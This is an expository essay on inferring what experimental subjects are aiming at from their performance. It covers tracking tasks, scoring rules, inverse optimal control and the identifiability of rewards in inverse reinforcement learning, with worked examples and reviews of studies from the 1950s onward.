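# Inferring what experimental subjects are trying to do from how they perform

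## The task, the score and the subject's own aim

Inferring an objective from performance means working out what a person was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. This is usually done in a laboratory, where an experimenter sets a task, a subject carries it out, and a computer logs some quantity such as the time taken or the distance from a target. The experimenter tends to judge how good the subject is at the task from this measurement, assuming that the subject was trying to do it whether the result is good or bad.

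Engineers who study how people steer machines noticed the gap decades ago. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, asked what standard would make a human operator's observed steering the best possible. Researchers more commonly assume a standard and then check how closely people's movements approach the ideal, as Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) point out in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, say that such comparisons assume the subject is carrying out the instructed task and pictures it the way the researcher built it. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* quotes a similar assumption about studies of human performance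 generally, that subjects are "alert and optimally motivated" and put the experimenter's task ahead of everything else.

### A cursor and an asterisk

*Effects of a Scutellaria baicalensis/Crataegus laevigata, magnesium and chromium supplement on stressed individuals* reports a trial that included a very simple tracking task. An asterisk wandered smoothly across a laptop screen at about 6 cm a second, and participants used a mouse to keep a cursor "as close to the asterisk as possible". Every 100 milliseconds the computer calculated the distance between the two in pixels. The experimenters then averaged the about 2,400 distances from a four-minute block into one number.

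The instructed goal is what the experimenter tells the subject to achieve, here staying close to the asterisk. The performance measure is the quantity the experimenter records and analyses, here the average distance in pixels. The two differ slightly, because "as close as possible" doesn't specify how to weigh one long lapse against many small misses, while averaging uses a particular weighting that the subject wasn't told about.

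A subject's objective is what they are actually trying to achieve, whatever the instructions were. In this trial, participants also had to count backwards aloud in threes, sevens or seventeens while they did the tracking task. Someone who cared about the arithmetic could reasonably have let the cursor drift.

A score, in the narrow sense, is a performance measure that the experimenter shows to the subject or uses to set the subject's pay. If the screen had displayed the average distance after each block, or if a bonus had depended on it, participants would have had a reason to care about that average in particular. Subjects can't use a measure to guide their performance if only the experimenter sees it.

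To reason about objectives exactly, researchers write them as a cost function: a formula that assigns a number to each possible behaviour, on the assumption that the subject tries to make the number as small as possible. Straub and Rothkopf analysed experiments in which people followed a randomly moving blob with a mouse cursor, and a simplified version of their cost function is

$$J=\sum_t \left[(x_t-y_t)^2 + c\,u_t^2\right]$$

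where $x_t$ is the position of the target at moment $t$, $y_t$ the position of the cursor, $u_t$ the size of the subject's action and $c$ the price the subject puts on effort. With $c$ at zero, only the tracking matters. As $c$ rises, the best behaviour under the formula involves less movement and a cursor that trails further behind.

Some goals are constraints, conditions that behaviour has to meet but that earn no extra credit once met. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* describes a task with such a goal. The subject has no target to follow, but must keep an unstable cursor within 10 cm of the centre for six seconds. The cursor runs off to one side unless the subject keeps moving a hand to counter it. The only score is the message that then appears on the screen, "Well Done!" or "Failed!". A subject who keeps the cursor at the centre throughout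 gets the same message as one who lets it hover near the edge.

Subjects can use different strategies, or ways of behaving, to satisfy the same goal. The experimenters told six people to keep the cursor at the centre at all times, and another six to keep it still anywhere on the screen. The two groups succeeded about equally often, but their hands moved differently. In the centring group, the hand lagged further behind the cursor and made larger movements relative to it. An experimenter with only the success rates could not have told the groups apart.

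Whether something is a strategy or an objective depends partly on how finely one describes the goal. Centring was the instructed goal for people told to "keep it at the centre", but it would be a strategy for someone told only "don't fail". Obermayer and Muckler left open whether subjects who go about a task differently are using different methods to reach the same goal or have different goals.

### Five errors

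Suppose two people track a target and the computer takes five readings of each person's error, in millimetres.

| | Subject A | Subject B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (mm) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | |
| Mean absolute error (mm) | 2 | 1.6 | B |
| Share of moments within 1 mm | 0% | 80% | B |
| Share of moments within 2 mm | 100% | 80% | A |
| Mean squared error (mm²) | 4 | 12.8 | A |
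| Largest error (mm) | 2 | 8 | A |

Squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones, so B's single miss of 8 mm outweighs four perfect readings. Raising each error to a power $p$ before averaging gives A a score of $2^p$ and B a score of $8^p/5$. These are equal at $p \approx 1.16$, well below the 2 used in squaring. B is ahead below that power and A above it. Relaxing the tolerance from 1 mm to 2 mm also reverses the order.

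Nothing in the table supports the conclusion that B was trying to keep the absolute error down and A the squared error. B may have cared a great deal about large errors but run the mouse off the edge of its mat once. A may have been aiming for the exact centre but lacked the steadiness to hit it, or may have kept the cursor 2 mm to one side so as not to cover the target.

The table compares A with B, but evidence about A's aim has to come from comparing what A did with what A could have done instead. Suppose the experimenter knew that both people could produce either row of errors at will. Then A cannot have been minimising mean absolute error, because A could have produced B's row, which has a lower one. A could still have been trying to minimise squared error, minimise the largest error or keep errors within the 2 mm tolerance.

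The best behaviour can also depend on the measure, even for people who know exactly the same things. Suppose the target stays on a mark four times in five and otherwise jumps 8 mm to the right without warning, and the subject has to place the cursor beforehand. Leaving the cursor on the mark produces exactly B's errors and gives a mean absolute error of 1.6 mm, the lowest possible. Shifting the cursor 1.6 mm to the right raises the mean absolute error to 2.56 mm but cuts the mean squared error from 12.8 to 10.24 mm², the lowest possible. In general, the median of the possible outcomes minimises expected absolute error, and the mean minimises expected squared error.

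Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly this can mislead. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean for the day, while a "pessimist" knew nothing and always forecast 0.05. The expert's squared error was much lower, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist's absolute error was slightly lower, 0.96 against 0.97. The expert was equally skilled in both comparisons. A forecaster with the same knowledge who was told in advance that absolute error would count would have given the median each day and scored 0.86. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) concludes that whoever chooses the scoring formula also chooses which kind of forecasting to encourage. That only works if forecasters know the formula, and a request for a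 "best prediction" leaves them to guess it, much as "as close as possible" does with a tracker.

### Three ways to get the aim wrong

An experimenter who infers a subject's aim from a performance measure can go wrong in three separate ways, none of which is the subject's clumsiness.

The subject may have adopted another goal. Obermayer and Muckler recount a study from 1960 in which an engineer named Leonard took mathematical descriptions of how people had tracked and asked whether other settings of the same descriptions would have given a lower mean squared error. The human results were mostly close to the calculated minimum. The exception was the control of the ailerons, which roll an aircraft, in a simulated chase in an F-80 jet. There the subject had handled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. On the aileron figures alone this pilot looks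 mediocre, when much of the shortfall may have come from a decision about what mattered. (Obermayer and Muckler's own complaint was that vague instructions left different subjects doing different tasks.)

The measure may depart from the instructed goal, so a subject can skilfully do exactly what the experimenter asked and still get the wrong score. *Age-group differences in diffusion MRI characteristics of cortico-cerebellar tracts and their association with bimanual performance* uses a two-handed tracking task in which the basic measure is the percentage of points along a path that the participant covers in the right order. To mark down people who move at the right speed and in the right direction but alongside the line, the researchers multiply that percentage by $1-\bar d/U$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance from the line and $U$ is 8. This correction is sensible, but it trades distance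 from the line against coverage of the path. Someone who covers the whole path at an average distance of 2 gets 75%, and so does someone who covers three quarters of it without straying at all. The researchers set $U$ at 8 to stop results from bunching at the top or bottom of the scale. That is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't help determine which of those two people did the task better.

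When several objectives predict the same behaviour, the experimenter cannot tell which one the subject was minimising, even if the subject is cooperative and the measure is faithful. The jumping target separated absolute from squared error only because its jumps all went one way, which pulled the mean away from the median. With a symmetrical bell curve the mean and the median coincide, so the best cursor position is the same for both. Obermayer and Muckler cite a stronger 1958 result by Sherman, that when the signals follow a bell curve, a predictor that minimises mean squared error also satisfies any other criterion that rises steadily with the size of the error. More trials of the same kind or a more skilful subject would not help. Identifiability is the question of whether the data could, even in principle, single out one of the candidate objectives.

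### Lack of skill

A subject may score poorly because they lack the skill to do better, even if they try harder, or because they have another aim that gives them a reason not to do what was asked. As a rough test, practice or an easier target helps a subject who lacks the skill, while a new instruction or a better reward can change the performance of a subject with another aim almost at once. The two causes are easy to confuse in a single set of results, which usually doesn't show how performance responds to these changes.

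A person's cursor may trail behind its target because they cannot see the target clearly, or because they see it well but would rather not move the mouse so much. Straub and Rothkopf simulated trackers who tried to limit the effort of moving and whose actions were variable, then analysed the simulated data with models that left out the effort. Those models attributed effects of saving effort to poor perception, so they overestimated how uncertain the trackers' perception was. The error was worse in the model that also left out the variability.

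Something similar may happen in intelligence testing. Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024), in *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*, gave 300 people an online version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test made up of visual puzzles. Everyone had the same instructions, time limit (40 minutes) and payment ($7.50). The best-performing quarter spent roughly three times as long on the hard items as the worst-performing quarter, and differences in how people responded to difficulty accounted for about 42% of the variance in results. Cheyette and Piantadosi take this as evidence that the test partly measures effort and strategy. That seems right, but they did not control how long anyone worked on an item, and people who can't see how to solve a puzzle have little reason to keep trying. Some of the 42% could therefore reflect differences in ability.

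Skill and aim can also differ together, as they do between older and younger adults. Older adults answer more slowly in simple two-choice tasks. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, pooled 25 samples totalling 1,503 people from studies that used the diffusion model. This model treats a decision as the gradual build-up of evidence to a boundary, and it separately estimates how fast a person takes in evidence and how much the person requires before answering. Older adults required more evidence, by about 0.73 of a standard deviation, which amounts to preferring accuracy over speed. They also took in evidence more slowly in perceptual and memory tasks, but faster when deciding whether a string of letters was a word. There were signs of publication bias in all the estimates, so their sizes are somewhat uncertain. Average response time depends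 on both how fast people take in evidence and how much they require, so nobody could estimate either from the average alone.

### Training a machine on a score

A designer who trains a machine on a score faces a related problem. Training adjusts the machine's internal settings to improve the score, which is normally a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the designer wants. The proxy can depart from that outcome just as average distance can depart from good tracking. Several objectives can also fit the training record equally well. If the asterisk was always the brightest thing on the screen during training, a machine that follows asterisks and a machine that follows bright spots will have identical scores, and the designer finds out which one it is when a brighter object appears. Competent pursuit of the unintended goal in a new situation is called goal misgeneralisation.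 The analogy is loose in one important way, because a human subject arrives with aims, such as getting home early or sparing a sore wrist, and the instructions and the score have to compete with them. A model at the start of training has no prior aims, and the training itself shapes any it comes to have. The contrast is weaker when an already trained model receives a new task, since it too arrives with dispositions, but those came from earlier training and not from a life outside the laboratory.

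## When behaviour can determine an objective, and when it cannot

Control engineers usually begin with a cost function and work out the best way to steer a machine under it. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse optimal control problem, which is to determine whether a given steering rule is optimal under some cost function and, if so, to find that function. Obermayer and Muckler applied this to people a year later, in a report for NASA. They took equations that other researchers had fitted to human tracking, assumed that each was the best possible solution to some problem, and calculated what that problem was.

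Part of their motive was dissatisfaction with the usual direction, from cost function to machine. Designers tended to try one cost function after another until the resulting machine looked good, so the real criterion was their own judgement, and they used the formula only to adjust the machine.

Without restrictions, any steering rule is optimal under some cost function, even a rule that sends an aircraft into ever wider swings. Kalman therefore limited his question to cost functions built from squares and to systems that obey linear equations with constant coefficients, have a single control and let the controller measure everything that matters. Obermayer and Muckler accepted these limits, though they admitted that this excluded many interesting problems.

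### The price of an error

In the simplest case there is one quantity, the tracking error $x$, which the subject wants to keep at zero. The error fades by itself at a rate $a$, and the subject's action $u$ pushes it down faster:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-ax+u,\qquad u=-Kx$$

The gain $K$ is how hard the subject pushes for each unit of error. Suppose that the subject is minimising

$$J=\int_0^\infty \left(Qx^2+Ru^2\right)dt$$

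where $Q$ is the price of error and $R$ the price of acting. The experimenter knows $a$ and $K$ and wants to find the prices.

Putting the second equation into the first gives $dx/dt=-(a+K)x$, so an error that starts at $x_0$ shrinks exponentially, and the total cost comes to

$$J=\frac{Q+RK^2}{2(a+K)}\,x_0^2$$

A larger gain removes the error sooner but raises the penalty for each push. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to $K$ is zero, which gives $Q=RK(K+2a)$. Setting $R=1$ gives $Q=K(K+2a)$, the formula Obermayer and Muckler derived by Kalman's more general method.

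If $K$ is 3, $a$ is 1 and the weight $R$ is 1, then the weight $Q$ is 15. With these weights, the cost is $3x_0^2$ for a gain of 3, about $3.17x_0^2$ for a gain of 2 and $3.1x_0^2$ for a gain of 4. Doubling both weights, to $Q = 30$ and $R = 2$, doubles all three costs and leaves the best gain at 3. Behaviour therefore fixes only the ratio of the weights, and Obermayer and Muckler set $R$ to 1 by convention.

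That ambiguity is harmless, like the choice between grams and ounces. Larger systems have a worse one. With three quantities to control, a cost function built from their squares and products has six separate weights, but the method yields only three. Obermayer and Muckler set the weights on the products to zero. They also deleted the reaction delay from the human equations, assuming it was inadvertent and not part of the subject's attempt to track well.

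The method is attractive partly because it might find a single aim behind different behaviours. Some of the equations came from Elkind's experiments, in which subjects tracked different kinds of signals. In three of his conditions, the published gains ranged from 3.6 to 44.7, but the inferred weight on error was always between 71 and 75. Across all his conditions, however, that weight ranged from about 7 to about 507.

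### Negative prices

The results for more complicated systems were stranger because some of the weights were negative, which would mean that the subject wanted the corresponding error to grow. The third of the three weights was negative in each of eight sets of results from Adams, who used a task in which the control changed the marker's speed.

Obermayer and Muckler didn't take the negative weights to mean that anybody wanted to track badly. The subjects may have been minimising something other than a sum of squares, such as absolute error, which could look like poor control under this method. The published equations may also have left out something the subjects responded to. A person can react to a marker's position, speed and acceleration, but researchers preferred short equations. Under Kalman's definition, a controller that ignores a relevant quantity isn't optimal. When Obermayer and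 Muckler added a moderate response to one missing quantity, they got an acceptable cost function without changing the other constants. This explains the negative weights, but it also means that whether a subject looks sensible can depend on a response the original researchers had not detected.

There were few data, generally from one subject in each condition, and Obermayer and Muckler called the work exploratory. They partly blamed vague instructions, since the theory requires a weight for the error, for its rates of change and for the use of the control. Until experimenters could convey these weights to subjects, they would be collecting data from people "doing various different tasks at their own whimsy".

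Even a full set of positive weights would not identify the subject's criterion, because the method covers only sums of squares. Sherman's result, that one predictor can be optimal for many error criteria at once, also holds for some signals that don't follow a bell curve. Brown extended it in 1962 to criteria that penalise misses on one side more than misses on the other. So a positive $Q$ shows that the behaviour is best under squared error, but the subject may have been using another criterion.

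### Beliefs and costs

Kalman's controller measures the machine's state exactly, but people have to guess the state from what they see and what they expect. An experimenter who wants to infer a subject's cost function therefore has to account for the subject's beliefs as well.

Suppose a target appears at a distance $s$ from a starting point and the subject moves a cursor a distance $r$ towards it. The subject sees the target through some blur and expects targets to be near the starting point, so on average the subject's best guess is $ws$, with $w$ somewhere between 0 and 1. At $w=1$ the expectation has no pull, and as $w$ falls it pulls the guess closer to zero. If the subject minimises $(r-s)^2+br^2$, where $b$ is the price of effort, the best response is

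$$r=\frac{ws}{1+b}$$

A subject with $w=0.8$ and $b=0$ moves 80 mm towards a target at 100 mm because the target seems to be at 80 mm. A subject with $w=1$ and $b=0.25$ sees the target in the right place but also moves 80 mm, having decided that the last 20 mm aren't worth the effort. More trials would allow us to estimate the 0.8 more precisely, but not to tell which subject produced it.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, studied the problem in a more realistic model, where perceptual blur and movement variability both grow with distance. Their simulated subjects fell short of targets either because they expected near ones or because they particularly disliked overshooting. Over 100 simulated data sets, the researchers estimated the subjects' expectations more accurately when they fixed the dislike of overshooting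 at its true value, and vice versa. They had the same trouble separating expectations from effort. In data from a real person who had to reproduce forces by hand, the inferred expectation depended heavily on which cost function the researchers assumed.

The experimenter can resolve the ambiguity by changing something that affects the subject's beliefs but not the costs. The simple formula is $w=v/(v+n)$, where $v$ is the variance of the targets that the subject expects and $n$ is the variance of the blur. If the first subject has $v=4$ and $n=1$, $w$ is the original 0.8. When the experimenter makes the target fainter, so that $n$ rises to 4, this subject's $w$ drops to 0.5 and the cursor stops at 50 mm. The second subject has no expectation about the targets and still moves 80 mm. For a subject with both an expectation and a dislike of effort, the ratio between the two responses determines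 $v$, and either response then gives $b$.

Straub and colleagues simulated such an experiment with 45 trials at each of two levels of blur, and estimated both expectation and effort with good precision. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less certain and the two quantities were harder to separate. The design relies on the costs staying the same at both levels, but they may not, because a subject who finds the blurrier target annoying may also stop making an effort.

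Researchers can also fix the costs and solve for the beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that did this. The researchers assumed that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0, restricted the form the beliefs could take, and inferred how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Few people would dispute that a professional wants to win, but it is much harder to be as confident about what a volunteer wants from a task with a mouse and an asterisk.

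### Rewards that explain too much

Researchers in machine learning usually write an objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent tries to get a large total over time. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring this function from the agent's choices.

A reward of zero for every action is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good, so it is useless for identifying an agent's objective. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can exclude this solution, since an agent with no preferences may act exactly like an agent that has them. They therefore require a method to find the right reward only for agents that do have preferences.

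According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the first methods looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, under which all behaviour performs equally well. But the researchers supply the preference for a wide margin over the alternatives, and the behaviour gives no reason to think that the true reward produces one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from behaviour known, or assumed, to be much worse. This seems better to the extent that somebody actually knows what bad performance looks like.

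Even after the zero reward is excluded, many rewards can fit the same behaviour. In a maze with a left and a right door, a subject who cares only about getting out quickly might value the left route at 5 points and the right route at 6. A second subject has the same tastes, but also gets 3 points of pleasure from opening the left door, which leads to a blue room, and 3 points of displeasure from leaving that room. These cancel, so the left route is still worth 5 to the second subject, and both subjects always turn right.

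Ng and colleagues described the general form of this trick in 1999 under the name of potential-based shaping. Pick any number $h(s)$ for each situation $s$, and replace the reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ there with

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to situation $s'$, and $\beta$, a number below 1, is how much the agent values the next moment relative to this one. The agent gains $h$ on arriving somewhere and gives it back on leaving. Over a long run everything cancels except $-h(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every way of behaving gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. (The maze ignores discounting and sets $h$ to 3 in the blue room and 0 elsewhere.)

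Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, encountered this problem with a simulated agent that had ten situations and five actions. They recovered a reward that closely reproduced the agent's behaviour but was wrong. The behaviour could not determine the reward because there are 50 rewards to find and only 40 free numbers in the behaviour, since the five action probabilities in each situation must add up to one. The ten missing numbers are the ten values of $h$.

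*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that every reward producing the same behaviour differs from the true one only by a term of this sort, provided that the agent picks better actions more often according to a fixed formula and the researcher already knows its beliefs and discounting. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general situations and actions, including continuous ones, and adds that the rewards for things the agent never encounters can take any value.

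That allows many bad explanations. As Rawat and Rust note, one can define the reward for each action as the logarithm of its probability. This reward always fits the behaviour perfectly, but it amounts to saying that people choose actions because they like them.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Rewards that produce the same behaviour in one situation can produce different behaviour when the situation changes, so it matters which one is right. Suppose the experimenter rebuilds the maze so that the left door bypasses the blue room, but keeps the journey just as long. The first subject still values the left route at 5 and turns right. The second now gets 3 points for opening the door and never loses them, so this subject values the left route at 8 and turns left.

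Changing the environment can also resolve the ambiguity. Shaping terms cancel only when actions have the consequences assumed in calculating those terms, so a false reward that fits behaviour in one environment will usually fail in another. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. The subject must want the same things in both environments and know what has changed. Someone who thinks the left door still leads to the blue room will behave as before, so the experimenter will learn nothing new.

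If a second environment isn't available, researchers can make an assumption instead. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each situation, such as doing nothing. In Cao and colleagues' example, this would supply exactly the ten missing numbers. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly, while the estimated rewards are false and predictions about new circumstances may fail. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the true reward has a simple structure, such as having mostly zero entries. This may suit a task with a single target, but it seems a poor description of a person who also cares about effort, boredom and what the experimenter thinks.

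A researcher may not need the exact reward. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that behaviour can answer some questions about what people would do in new circumstances even when it does not determine the reward. For two-player games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly aims only for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses as the true one. Even this can be impossible if the researcher sees only one fixed pair of strategies, because the players may never reach situations that would reveal their other preferences.

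### Irrational subjects

All of these theorems assume that the subject chooses well, or makes mistakes in a way the researcher can already describe. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They represent a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They then ask whether a researcher who sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, can recover $R$ and $p$.

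Behaviour alone cannot determine an objective. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Suppose a subject's cursor always sits 2 mm to the right of the target. The subject may want to be on the target and misjudge where it is, or may want to be 2 mm to the right and be perfectly accurate. The subject may also hate being 2 mm to the right above all else and reliably choose the worst available option.

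The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and most of the paper is about why this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. A program that produces this pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the behaviour itself. From the behaviour, a few more short instructions produce each of three absurd explanations:

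| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Behaves this way regardless of the reward | Zero for everything |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest explanation, so a preference for simplicity can't eliminate them. The sensible explanation also has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour, in which the person wants the exact opposite and chooses the actions that serve that goal worst. The counterpart is about the same length because it adds only two minus signs.

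A person who competently pursues a goal will do the same thing in every maze as a person who has the opposite goal but systematically acts against it, so testing subjects in more environments doesn't help here as it did with shaping.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument has a weak point, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. They assume a "reasonable" language, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily. They also believe that the sensible explanation is considerably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to state every human bias exactly, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a plausible conjecture, and they give arguments for it, but they don't prove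 it. The reversed twin is harder to rule out, since it is nearly as short as the sensible explanation in any language where changing a sign takes little code.

Still, people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't have come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and think a small number might be enough to infer an objective from behaviour. Engineers who train reward models on human feedback also need some assumption of this kind.

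In a laboratory, the experimenter can test some of the assumptions separately. If a subject holds the cursor 2 mm off the target, the experimenter can freeze the screen and ask whether the cursor is left of the target, right of it or on it. A subject who says "on it" is probably misperceiving the position, while one who says "to the right" probably has some reason for keeping the cursor there. The theorem still applies, because a perverse subject would also answer the question backwards. But the experimenter now has to assume only that the subject is trying to answer an easy question correctly, which is much safer than assuming that the subject's objective throughout the task was the one in the instructions.

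## Tracking experiments that vary the scoring rule

An experimenter can also test what a subject is aiming at by changing the scoring rule while keeping the task the same. A subject who tracks the same way under every rule probably isn't using the score, while one whose tracking changes is at least paying attention to it. Researchers studying human control of machines tried this in the 1960s. They already knew that changing the measure could alter an experiment's apparent results even when nobody's behaviour had changed.

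### Where to draw the circle

One of the most common measures in early tracking research was time on target, the percentage of a run that the subject spends within a fixed distance of the target. Bahrick, Fitts and Briggs (1957) pointed out in *Learning curves* that this distance is arbitrary and can constrain the shape of a learning curve, the graph of how performance improves with practice. They warned that such curves could mislead theorists.

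Suppose a learner's errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ (roughly, the size of a typical error) that falls by 4 mm every week. If the experimenter counts the learner as on target within a distance $T$, the fraction of time on target is $2\Phi(T/\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

| Week | Typical error (mm) | Within 2 mm | Within 8 mm | Within 20 mm |
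|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8% | 31% | 68% |
| 2 | 16 | 10% | 38% | 79% |
| 3 | 12 | 13% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 5 | 4 | 38% | 95% | 100% |

With the 2 mm threshold, the learner seems to struggle for three weeks and then get the hang of it. With the 20 mm threshold, the same learner makes quick progress and then stops. The curves differ because of the threshold, so a psychologist would be wrong to explain the first by a late insight or the second by boredom.

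Comparisons between people also depend on the threshold. A person with a typical error of 4 mm and another with a typical error of 8 mm have almost the same time on target at the 20 mm threshold, but very different times at 8 mm. If only one of them were offered a bonus, their scores at 20 mm would suggest that the bonus made no difference. Experimenters can avoid this problem by recording the distances themselves, which lets them calculate time on target for any threshold afterwards.

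Even a perfect record of the distances reflects both the person and the machine. Taylor and Birmingham made this objection in their 1959 paper *That confounded system performance measure*. The simple system from the 1965 inverse calculation illustrates it. In that system, the error fades by itself at a rate $a$ and the operator pushes it down with a gain $K$. If small random disturbances keep knocking the marker off target, the mean squared error settles at a level proportional to $1/(a+K)$. When practice raises a novice's $K$ from 1 to 3, the mean squared error falls by two thirds on a machine with $a=0$, which corrects nothing by itself, but by only a sixth on a machine with $a=9$. The operator has learned the same thing in both cases, but an experimenter who had only the error scores from the second machine might conclude that the operator had hardly tried.

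### A dollar a second

In *Interrelationships Between Tracking Performance Measures, Control Dynamics, and the Effects of Incentives*, Tanck and Stokes (1963) scored the same tracking in seven ways and then paid students according to one of those scores. The students sat in a flight simulator and used a stick to bring a drifting dot back to a small circle at the centre of a screen. In this task, called compensatory tracking, the screen shows only the error, so subjects can't see how much of it comes from the disturbance and how much from their own movements. The stick controlled the dot in one of three ways. In rate control, its position set the dot's speed. In lag control, it set the dot's position after a short delay. The third type combined the two.

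The researchers told the students to "keep the dot in the circle", which is a constraint, and to "try to center the dot within the circle", which is more demanding. They also asked them to perform steadily and consistently, and said the study was meant to check the equipment. The students came once a week for three weeks. Before the last runs, 31 of them heard a tape recording that offered a dollar for every second they added to their previous week's time on target, with prizes of $50 and $25 for the biggest gains. Another five continued without an offer.

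This table shows average results from the second week and the final runs. Both kinds of error are in arbitrary units. Root mean square error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Measure and control | Paid group | Unpaid group |
|---|---|---|
| Time on target, rate | 20.4% → 29.7% | 16.1% → 19.8% |
| Time on target, lag | 19.6% → 30.6% | 15.6% → 24.2% |
| Time on target, rate with lag | 16.1% → 21.3% | 11.9% → 16.9% |
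| Mean absolute error, rate | 17.5 → 13.5 | 25.6 → 21.0 |
| Mean absolute error, lag | 19.4 → 13.3 | 28.1 → 19.1 |
| Mean absolute error, rate with lag | 24.5 → 19.5 | 40.1 → 26.5 |
| Root mean square error, rate | 25.9 → 34.4 | 58.1 → 51.6 |
| Root mean square error, lag | 34.0 → 32.4 | 63.0 → 55.4 |
| Root mean square error, rate with lag | 37.2 → 38.8 | 75.2 → 53.5 |

With rate control, the paid students gained about 19 seconds on target out of the three and a half minutes that the researchers scored. The money they could earn for performance was large compared with the fixed pay of $20 for all three sessions. Their mean absolute error also fell, but their root mean square error did not improve. Tanck and Stokes found this somewhat surprising because root mean square error was among the measures designers used most. They attributed the result to occasional wide excursions of the dot and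 suggested that this measure is not easily affected by motivation.

But the students were paid for keeping the dot inside the circle, not for a low root mean square error. They earned nothing while the dot was outside, whether it was just past the circle or at the edge of the screen. Sharp corrections that usually land the dot in the circle but occasionally send it far away are a good gamble under that rule, though they would be a bad one if the score were squared error. So the students may have been trying harder, or they may have had a slightly different goal. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group with a bonus for a low root mean square error. The evidence for wide excursions is also fairly thin, since it comes mostly from the rate control, where the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

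Comparing the paid group with the unpaid one makes the effect of the money harder to judge. Tanck and Stokes tested each group separately, found no significant change in the unpaid one, and attributed the paid group's improvement to the incentive. But with five people, even a large change can fail to reach significance. The unpaid students' time on target rose with all three controls, presumably through practice. Subtracting their gains leaves the paid group with an advantage of about 5.5 percentage points for the rate control, 2.5 for the lag control and 0.3 for the combination. Mean absolute error fell more in the unpaid group with all three controls. Root mean square error also fell in the unpaid group with all three, but in the paid group it fell only with the lag control, and by less. We would expect this if the bonus made people focus on staying in the circle and neglect large misses,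 but the unpaid students also began with much larger errors and had more room to improve. I wouldn't put much weight on results from five students either way.

The choice of threshold may explain another finding. The type of control significantly changed the effect of the incentive on only two of the seven measures, time on target and "hits", the number of times the dot entered the circle. Both depend on where the circle's edge is. In the paid group, mean absolute error fell by 5.0 with the combined control and by only 4.0 with rate control, yet time on target rose much less with the combined control. Errors that followed a bell curve would show much the same pattern, with the fall of 5.0 raising time on target from 16% to about 20% and the fall of 4.0 raising it from 20% to about 26%. This calculation is rough, because the students' errors included more large misses than a bell curve allows,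 but it suggests that the combined control needn't have reduced anyone's motivation.

Which subjects appeared skilled also depended on the measure. Before the offer of money, the correlation between time on target and root mean square error ranged from −0.20 to −0.45, depending on the control, so either measure accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in the other. Hits correlated well with time on target, but Tanck and Stokes rejected them as a measure of skill because a subject could develop a technique for collecting them. For example, a subject could wobble the dot back and forth across the edge of the circle.

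### A score on display

In *The effects of performance-scoring criteria on compensatory tracking behavior*, Miller (1965) continuously showed a subject his score during tracking. The score was a weighted sum of mean squared error and mean squared stick movement, and Miller tried several sets of weights. The subject adapted his tracking to each set, mainly by changing his gain. Miller concluded that a well-trained subject is good at optimising his behaviour for a given score, and that experimenters should think harder about which scores they display.

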